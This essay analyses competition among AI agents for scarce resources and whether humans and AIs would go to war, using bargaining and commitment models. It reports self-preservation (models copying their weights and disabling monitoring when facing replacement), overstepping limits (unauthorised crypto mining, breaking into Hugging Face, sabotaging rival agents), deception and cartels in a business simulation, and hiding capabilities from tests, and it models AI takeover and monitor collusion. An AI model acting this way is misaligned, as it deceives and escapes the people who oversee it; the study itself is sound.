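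Role-play can still do damage if the agent controls a real bank account or power grid. But if an agent attacks because of how a prompt describes its situation, its developers may be able to prevent the attack by changing the description. This fix would be much less reliable if the agent sought resources in every situation and looked for other ways to get them.

### Crowding without hostility

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without a goal of harming anyone. GovSim, a benchmark that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, gives agents a shared resource, such as fish in a lake, that grows back unless they take too much. Mohammadi and Yavari cite it as evidence that agents often overuse such resources, and say it emphasises communication as the way to get agents to cooperate.

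Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested more levels of scarcity. Seven agents running on very small models (124 to 410 million parameters) repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. The prompt gave them no goal, only a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and a separate program turned each model's predictions into choices. In the most elaborate version, where agents adjusted their behaviour and formed groups, they overloaded the resource 91.5 per cent of the time when it had room for one agent, but hardly ever when it had room for five or six.

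Johnson found that agents choosing at random did much better than the others when the resource was scarce. But the comparison was unfair, because Johnson set the random agents' probability of trying to use the resource equal to the share of agents it could serve, which the other agents didn't know. If the resource could serve one agent out of seven, each random agent would try to use it in one round out of seven on average, and together they would overload it only about 26 per cent of the time. Johnson also cites a test in which larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game.

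*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The experiment shows that agents can waste a scarce resource, but Anthropic doesn't report varying the bandwidth, so the result doesn't show how the waste would change as the resource got scarcer.

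Copies of the same model are especially likely to crowd each other, because they tend to make the same choice. Suppose ten agents choose between two services that can each handle five. If all ten choose the same one, only five get served. If each tosses a coin, about 8.8 get served on average, and if they agree to split evenly, all ten get served.

A larger supply doesn't immediately solve this problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents left part of a service unused after its capacity had recovered, even though they had correct information about the recovery. They began to use the spare capacity once they could all see that somebody had succeeded. Agents could therefore keep behaving as if a resource were scarce for some time after growth had ended the shortage.

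### Incompatible tasks and aggressive training

Anthropic also gave agents tasks that could not all be completed. In each episode, three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work.

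Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. In several episodes, Mythos 5's agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks.

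This is better evidence about AI systems now in use than the experiments with small models are, but it isn't evidence about scarcity. The agents fought because they had conflicting instructions about which of three languages one program should end up in, and ten times as much computing power would not have resolved that conflict. They could start fighting without any desire for power or status.

Training can make agents more aggressive even when the supply of resources hasn't changed. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business and in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

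### Cases outside these experiments

Clear cases of deployed agents competing with each other for computing power are hard to find. The closest involves ROME, an agent described in *Let It Flow* (2025) by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. During training, ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission and set off internal security alarms, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Tom's Hardware quotes a passage from the team's paper saying that the agent was "quietly diverting compute away from training" and had not been prompted to mine.

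ROME's behaviour is harder to dismiss as role-play than an attack in a simulated world, because ROME used real chips and nobody had described a struggle for survival to it. But it had no rival agent, and the incident doesn't show that it was short of computing power or wanted money. Mining could have been a habit that training happened to reinforce.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites another case, in which programs gathering training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down. This was real competition for limited capacity, but the programs' operators may have set the rate of requests, so the case is little evidence of what AI agents choose to do.

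When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, they cooperated with each other instead of competing. Anderson describes how they set up a hidden message board and used attack methods that other agents had posted there. Those methods were non-rival, but the agents might have been less willing to share a limited supply of chips.

### Testing amounts and rank separately

None of these experiments can show whether agents respond to how much they have or to having more than others. In DECIDE-SIM, all four agents began with the same amount, and the Energy Society experiment halved the number of questions for every agent. A better experiment would vary an agent's own supply independently of its position relative to a rival.

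Suppose two agents each have a task that takes 200 units of computing time. The table shows four ways to divide the supply, with the first agent's amount listed first.

| | Rival has half as much | Rival has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| **Too little for the first agent's task** | 100 and 50 | 100 and 200 |
| **More than enough for it** | 1,000 and 500 | 1,000 and 2,000 |

The first agent could do its task, steal computing time, or pay a small amount to destroy some of its rival's. If it cared only about its task, it might steal in the top row, but it would have no reason to steal in the bottom row or to destroy anything in either row. If it cared about rank, it might destroy its rival's computing time even when it had 1,000 units itself, perhaps more often when its rival had 2,000.

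Researchers would need to repeat all four versions with different goals, such as finishing the task, maximising computing time and finishing ahead of the rival. If an agent told to finish ahead sabotaged its rival, it would just be following instructions. Sabotage by an agent told only to finish its task would be much stronger evidence of a preference for rank, especially if it continued when the researchers reworded the prompt or hid the choice inside ordinary work. They would also need current models and far more than six trials, since reliably distinguishing a 10 per cent sabotage rate from a 20 per cent rate takes about 200 runs per condition.

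Growth that multiplied both agents' supplies by ten would move them from the top row to the bottom without changing which had more. If theft and sabotage mostly disappeared in the bottom row, that would suggest growth would reduce conflict between such agents. If theft and sabotage depended only on whether the rival had more, such growth would make no difference.

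## Would humans and AI agents fight over what stays scarce?

In simulated worlds, some language models took power meant for hospitals or attacked a neighbour for its energy, while others shut down without breaking a rule. Such experiments are a poor guide to what far more capable agents would do with real land, chips and power stations. The argument that they would fight people for these things has five premises:

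1. Some AI agents will pursue aims of their own.
2. No amount of resources will be enough for those aims.
3. The agents will need resources that people hold.
4. Taking those resources will cost them less than trading for them.
5. Neither side will be able to trust the other to keep a deal.

Anyone who accepts all five should expect a fight, or a takeover too one-sided to be called a fight. Rejecting one of them makes a fight less likely, but people could still lose most of what they have through peaceful sales and bargains.

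### Aims of their own

Companies want AI that can carry out long plans without supervision, and such a system has to pursue goals. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* adds that training may not give a model the goals its developers wanted. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites tests in which researchers told models they would be replaced by systems with different goals. Some models put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable monitoring, and copied what they believed were their own weights to another server.

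These models may have been playing the part the story suggested, as the agents that attacked for energy probably were. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that if AI remains a tool, everyone else still has to bargain, but with the people who control the AI rather than with the AI itself.

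The premise requires only that some agents have aims of their own, and with enough different systems in use, it would be surprising if none did. But to threaten anyone, those agents would also have to be powerful or able to work together. Goldstein thinks they could work together without a government, as guerrillas do in a civil war.

### Would they ever have enough?

How much an AI wants affects how much it will risk. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning everything in a war, and ignore any losses from fighting. If it values each additional unit as much as the last, it will turn down any offer below 90 per cent of the total. If 1 per cent would give it all it wants, it will accept 1 per cent, because war carries a 10 per cent chance of getting nothing.

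AIs may come to want some things that developers could easily provide. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, 2026) recommends that developers consider granting such wishes as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously, since refusing creates a needless conflict. Forethought has published a related proposal for AIs that value each additional unit of resources less than the one before.

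Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, doubts that companies would stop at modest AIs. If OpenAI built one that went off to live in the woods with a small solar panel, it would call the project a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. For example, in a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found another way into the system, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort.

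However, an AI can pursue a limited goal persistently. Yudkowsky's own comparison is with the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. But Stockfish has no use for a second chessboard once it has won. The o1 test is good evidence that AIs will try hard to achieve their goals, but weak evidence about how much those goals will require.

Greedy agents could also overtake modest ones without fighting. Once machines do all the work, Trammell expects nearly all wealth to end up with people who were already rich, and among them with those who save most and invest for the long run. Suppose two owners each earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth, but one spends half of that income and the other spends nothing. If the saver starts with 1 per cent of their combined wealth, the two will be equally rich after about 99 years. With faster growth the saver catches up sooner, in about 37 years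 if both earn 30 per cent.

Patel applied this reasoning to AI on his podcast, suggesting that the firms and agents most eager to grow would dominate the economy. Imas objected that people rarely accumulate wealth for its own sake. Most run out of things they want to buy and use their money to win admiration, and everyone eventually dies. Trammell answered that a few people have always wanted more, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations gave it away. An AI that never died would not have to leave its wealth to others.

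The argument is convincing about who would own the most in the long run, provided nobody taxes the savers heavily. It is much weaker as a prediction of violence, because an AI that can get rich by saving has good reason to want courts that protect savings.

Selection among AI systems could be faster. In Mohseni's model, AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned AI, one that shares people's aims, leaves them 10 per cent of its resources, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch the misaligned AI half the time and take 30 per cent of its resources, it loses 15 per cent on average. That is more than the 10 per cent it saves, so it dies out. If they catch it only a quarter of the time, it loses 7.5 per cent on average and spreads.

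If the monitors are AIs from the same population, the misaligned ones may not report each other. In this example, they would take over once they made up more than a third of the population. Developers can prevent this by using outside monitors and retiring misaligned models, as long as they can identify them.

### Do they need what people have?

Even an agent with unlimited wants might leave people alone if it could get everything it needed elsewhere. The solar system has far more energy and material than Earth, so some optimists expect very capable AIs to look there for resources.

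Yudkowsky replies that AIs would still have to give up some energy to spare Earth. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, which is about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's output. That is the same fraction as $77 of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77 but might not do it, and an AI might likewise not give up the sunlight.

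This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone. But if an AI cares about people even slightly, it matters a great deal how little it would give up to spare them. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth. He accepts that an AI could easily spare this if it wanted to, but then its concern for people would be protecting them.

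Mohseni works out how much concern an AI would need. Let care be the weight, from 0 to 1, that it puts on people's welfare instead of its own goal. To keep people as well off as they were before AI, it needs at least

care = cost to the AI's goal / (cost to the AI's goal + benefit to people)

Suppose the resources people need would benefit them by 1, or add 1 to the AI's goal if the AI used them instead. The AI then needs a care of at least one half to leave those resources to people. If it becomes nine times better at using them, they would add 9 to its goal, and it needs a care of at least 0.9. But if growth also lets people live equally well on a ninth of the resources, the resources they need would again add only 1 to the AI's goal, and a care of one half is still enough.

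The exact figures depend on the units, but they show that growth would have to reduce the resources people need as fast as it finds new uses for those resources. Mohseni doubts that this can continue forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy. An AI whose goal had a limit would not keep finding new uses, so the care it needed would stop rising.

The third premise is most plausible early on. Until AIs can build much in space, their chips and power stations must be on Earth, where people own the land and use the energy. Competition may therefore be most intense while people still have a lot of control over AIs. It need not be violent, since AIs could outbid people, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario.

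### Would taking be cheaper than trading?

A common reason to expect trade is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Working alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours and Sylvania spends 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia spends 25 hours and Sylvania spends 45.

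Trade saves Freedonia one hour. But if using Sylvania's land would save it two, Freedonia would gain more by taking the land, unless invading would use up more than the extra hour. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than ignoring each other, but it doesn't show that trading is better than conquest. American farmers once needed horses and mules, but most of the animals disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

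Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume, because AIs' time may become too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. On Patel's podcast, Trammell raised the problem that if AIs do nine-tenths of a job very quickly and well, a person doing the last tenth could slow down the whole job or make the result worse.

Mohseni combines these considerations into a test for an AI that doesn't care about people at all. It might still leave them as well off as before if

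share of resources people need < share of output they add + share of output they could destroy

Suppose people need 10 per cent of resources, add 5 per cent to the AI's output and could destroy another 10 per cent in a conflict. Their leverage is 15 per cent, which is more than they need, so a deal that protects them is possible. If the AI then becomes ten times more productive and people can do only the same absolute amount of damage, that damage falls to 1 per cent of output. Their leverage drops to 6 per cent, which is less than they need. Growth could make a deal possible again by letting people live just as well on 5 per cent of resources.

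Even 15 per cent would not help everyone equally. If many people can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut each other until they earn little from it. Those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, perhaps a few owners of chip factories, will have the bargaining power.

Taking also carries risks. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it is about as capable as a person, it could be caught stealing and switched off, and then it would make no more paperclips. If it can legally earn money and own property, it can buy paperclips instead. Like Colombian farm workers, it has more to lose by fighting when its legal income is higher.

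Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formula for this choice. An AI earns 1 unit of reward per step, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. With γ again measuring how much it values later rewards,

value of cooperating = 1 / (1 − γ × (1 − p))

value of taking over = γ / (1 − γ) − cost of takeover

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, cooperating is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 minus its cost. So taking over is worth more than cooperating if its cost is less than about 49.

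Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. If failure instead meant being shut down with no further reward, the AI would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success, even if the attempt carried no other penalty. If the chance of people shutting it down were only 0.1 per cent per step, cooperating would be worth about 91 and the AI would need a 92 per cent chance. This supports Barnett's view that an AI with less to fear from people has less reason to attack them, but reducing that fear helps little once an AI is almost certain to win.

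A reader of Barnett's essay objected that AIs could own property and still profit from crime. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus that makes people ill, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth. Barnett accepts that rights would not restrain every possible AI, but thinks laws could give the vast majority good reason to cooperate. That depends on the police catching offenders often enough, which in this example means more than half the time.

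### A bargain that both sides prefer to war

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational opponents ever go to war. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting.

Suppose humans and an AI side dispute resources worth 1. The AI side would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The AI side can therefore expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and humans can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Humans do better than this if the AI side's share is below 0.8, so any AI share between 0.6 and 0.8, the bargaining range, is better than war for both sides.

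A peaceful deal can still be bad for humans. If the AI side's chance of winning were 0.95, it would not accept a share below 0.85, so humans would get at most 0.15. *Agenda*, which proposes ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, gives a more extreme example, in which an AI that could almost certainly take over offers people 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe to avoid the small risk of losing. Mohseni stresses that bargaining protects only what each side could get without a deal, which for people may be much less than they had before AI.

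The bargaining range also depends on both sides caring about what war destroys. If each cares only about its share of what is left, as people do when they care only about rank, war destroys nothing they value. In the first example, only a split of exactly 70 to 30 would then be as good as war for both, and even a tiny disagreement about the odds could start a fight.

When both sides care about the cost of fighting, it takes a larger disagreement about who would win to rule out a deal. If the AI side thinks its chance of winning is 0.9, it will demand a share of at least 0.8. If humans think the AI side's chance is 0.5, they will concede no more than 0.6, and no deal will satisfy both. Goldstein expects large disagreements. Nobody can tell from a test score how an AI would do in a war, and there have been no wars between people and AIs to learn from. People may also be overconfident because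 they think of AIs as obedient tools.

Better testing would help, but an AI may have reason to do badly on the tests. Mohseni also finds that if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by hiding its abilities, even if it has good intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to stop an AI on capability alone.

### When one side is getting stronger

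Humans and AI agents may fight even if they agree on each side's odds of winning, because those odds are about to change. Suppose they divide a prize of 1 now and another prize later, and the AI side's chance of winning a war rises from 0.3 to 0.95 in between. Each side loses 0.1 of a period's prize if they fight in that period, and whoever wins a war now gets both prizes.

If the later prize is also 1, humans can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting now. If they keep the peace, the AI side could offer them at most the whole first prize, worth 1. By the second period, however, it could get 0.85 from war, so it would leave humans no more than 0.15. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.15 to humans, so they do better by attacking.

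Both sides would prefer war to be avoided by the AI side promising humans 70 per cent of each prize. Humans would get 1.4 instead of the 1.3 they could expect from war, and the AI side would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But the AI side has a commitment problem. It can't credibly make this promise, because in the second period it could fight for 0.85 instead of settling for 0.3.

Growth can make the problem better or worse. The table shows what happens if the second prize is ten times larger.

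| | Humans' result from fighting now | Most they can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| **No growth** | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| **Tenfold growth, whoever wins** | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| **Tenfold growth, but only with peace** | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In the second row, growth makes the future more valuable to whoever controls it, so humans have even more reason to fight while they are strong. In the third row, war would destroy the growth, so humans do better by accepting a small share of a large prize. Growth favours peace when it depends on both sides surviving. In this example, humans would keep the peace even if some growth survived a war, as long as war reduced the second prize from 10 to less than about 2.7.

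If people won by destroying the AIs, they would lose the growth the AIs would have produced, an outcome close to the third row. They would be more tempted to attack if they expected to win and then build obedient replacements. The AIs would be just as tempted once they could run the chip factories and power stations without people.

Goldstein thinks AI development is especially likely to create commitment problems because AIs can gain abilities suddenly and may eventually improve themselves. When power shifts gradually, the two sides can keep adjusting their deal. A sudden shift gives the weaker side little time to do so. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor rather than wait to see what Iraq would do with it. Some compromises also shift power. An AI that agrees to an off-switch becomes easier to defeat, so it has less bargaining power in the next dispute.

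If a war started, it might be hard to limit. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does, so each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes shown restraint by stopping at a border or sparing each other's cities. AIs may have no cities or territory to spare, which would leave fewer obvious places to stop.

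### Property and contract rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein blame part of the danger on current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it and can be switched off or retrained at will. If the AI's goals overlap only 40 per cent with its owner's, the owner gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap 80 per cent, and the AI gains by resisting. As in Ana and Ben's contest over grander cars, both sides have reason to attack even though both end up worse off.

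Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against switching AIs off would not prevent conflict between humans and AIs, because people can't credibly promise to keep it as AIs become more capable. Any benefit the law gave AIs would also come at people's expense. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A laboratory could then give an AI computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment, and both would gain. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but it couldn't enforce a promise by one side not to destroy the other, because nobody would be left to sue if the promise were broken. Fines could also deter AIs that owned property, because they would have something to lose.

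Suppose an AI earns 3 a year from trading with people but could instead seize property worth 40. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the trade is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60, so it gains more by trading than by stealing. But if it comes to need people less and trade brings in only 1 a year, the trade is worth 20 and it would gain more by stealing.

Mohseni objects that the gains from trade shrink as AIs stop depending on people, so the proposed rights work least well with the most capable AIs. Salib and Goldstein partly agree. They set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, but they think some AIs far more capable than people could still benefit from trade.

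The reader who objected to Barnett's argument also thinks some bargains would amount to extortion. An AI could threaten to release a virus unless people paid it, and they would be better off paying than suffering an epidemic. This counts as a peaceful settlement in the bargaining model, but the AI could soon demand more.

Property rights also let AIs save. A patient AI could come to own most of the world's land by lawful means, and the courts would then protect its property from people. The proposal seems most useful while AIs are strong enough to cause serious harm but still gain a lot from dealing with people. It would reduce the risk of war in that period, but it might make people poorer relative to AIs later.

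### Could AIs make better promises?

AIs may be able to make commitments that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents that each choose a program to bargain for them and show it to the other. A program can make its demands depend on the other's. For example, it can ask for everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. This avoids a simple race in which whoever commits first wins.

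The agents can still end up fighting. If one commits to taking at least 50 per cent and the other to at least 70, they can't both get what they demand. They may make such commitments before they know enough about each other, and DiGiovanni does not assume they will find a Nash equilibrium. The model leaves out private information, wider reputations and the choices of human developers, so it can't show how often bargaining would fail.

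The 2026 essay *Freeing Thucydides* is more hopeful. Countries have never had an enforcer above them that they all trusted, and AIs might supply one. Two rivals could inspect each other's AIs, or jointly train a new one and give it control of their weapons. If they wanted something they couldn't divide, they could draw lots for it, with the odds matching each side's chance of winning a war. That could settle even a dispute over who ranks first, unless one side valued the other's losses for their own sake.

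A commenter on the essay replied that rising stakes might make a country attack before anyone had built such an enforcer. It is hard to predict which would come first, because faster AI progress would bring better enforcement sooner but also shift power more quickly.

People would also have to trust the enforcer. Two AIs might be able to check each other's weights in ways no human could follow, so a deal secure between them might offer people nothing. AIs loyal to a few political leaders could help those leaders divide the world at everyone else's expense. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, only an AI that cares about them, or a constraint built into the AI, can enforce laws in their favour. People would therefore get better terms by securing binding commitments while they can still stop AI development.
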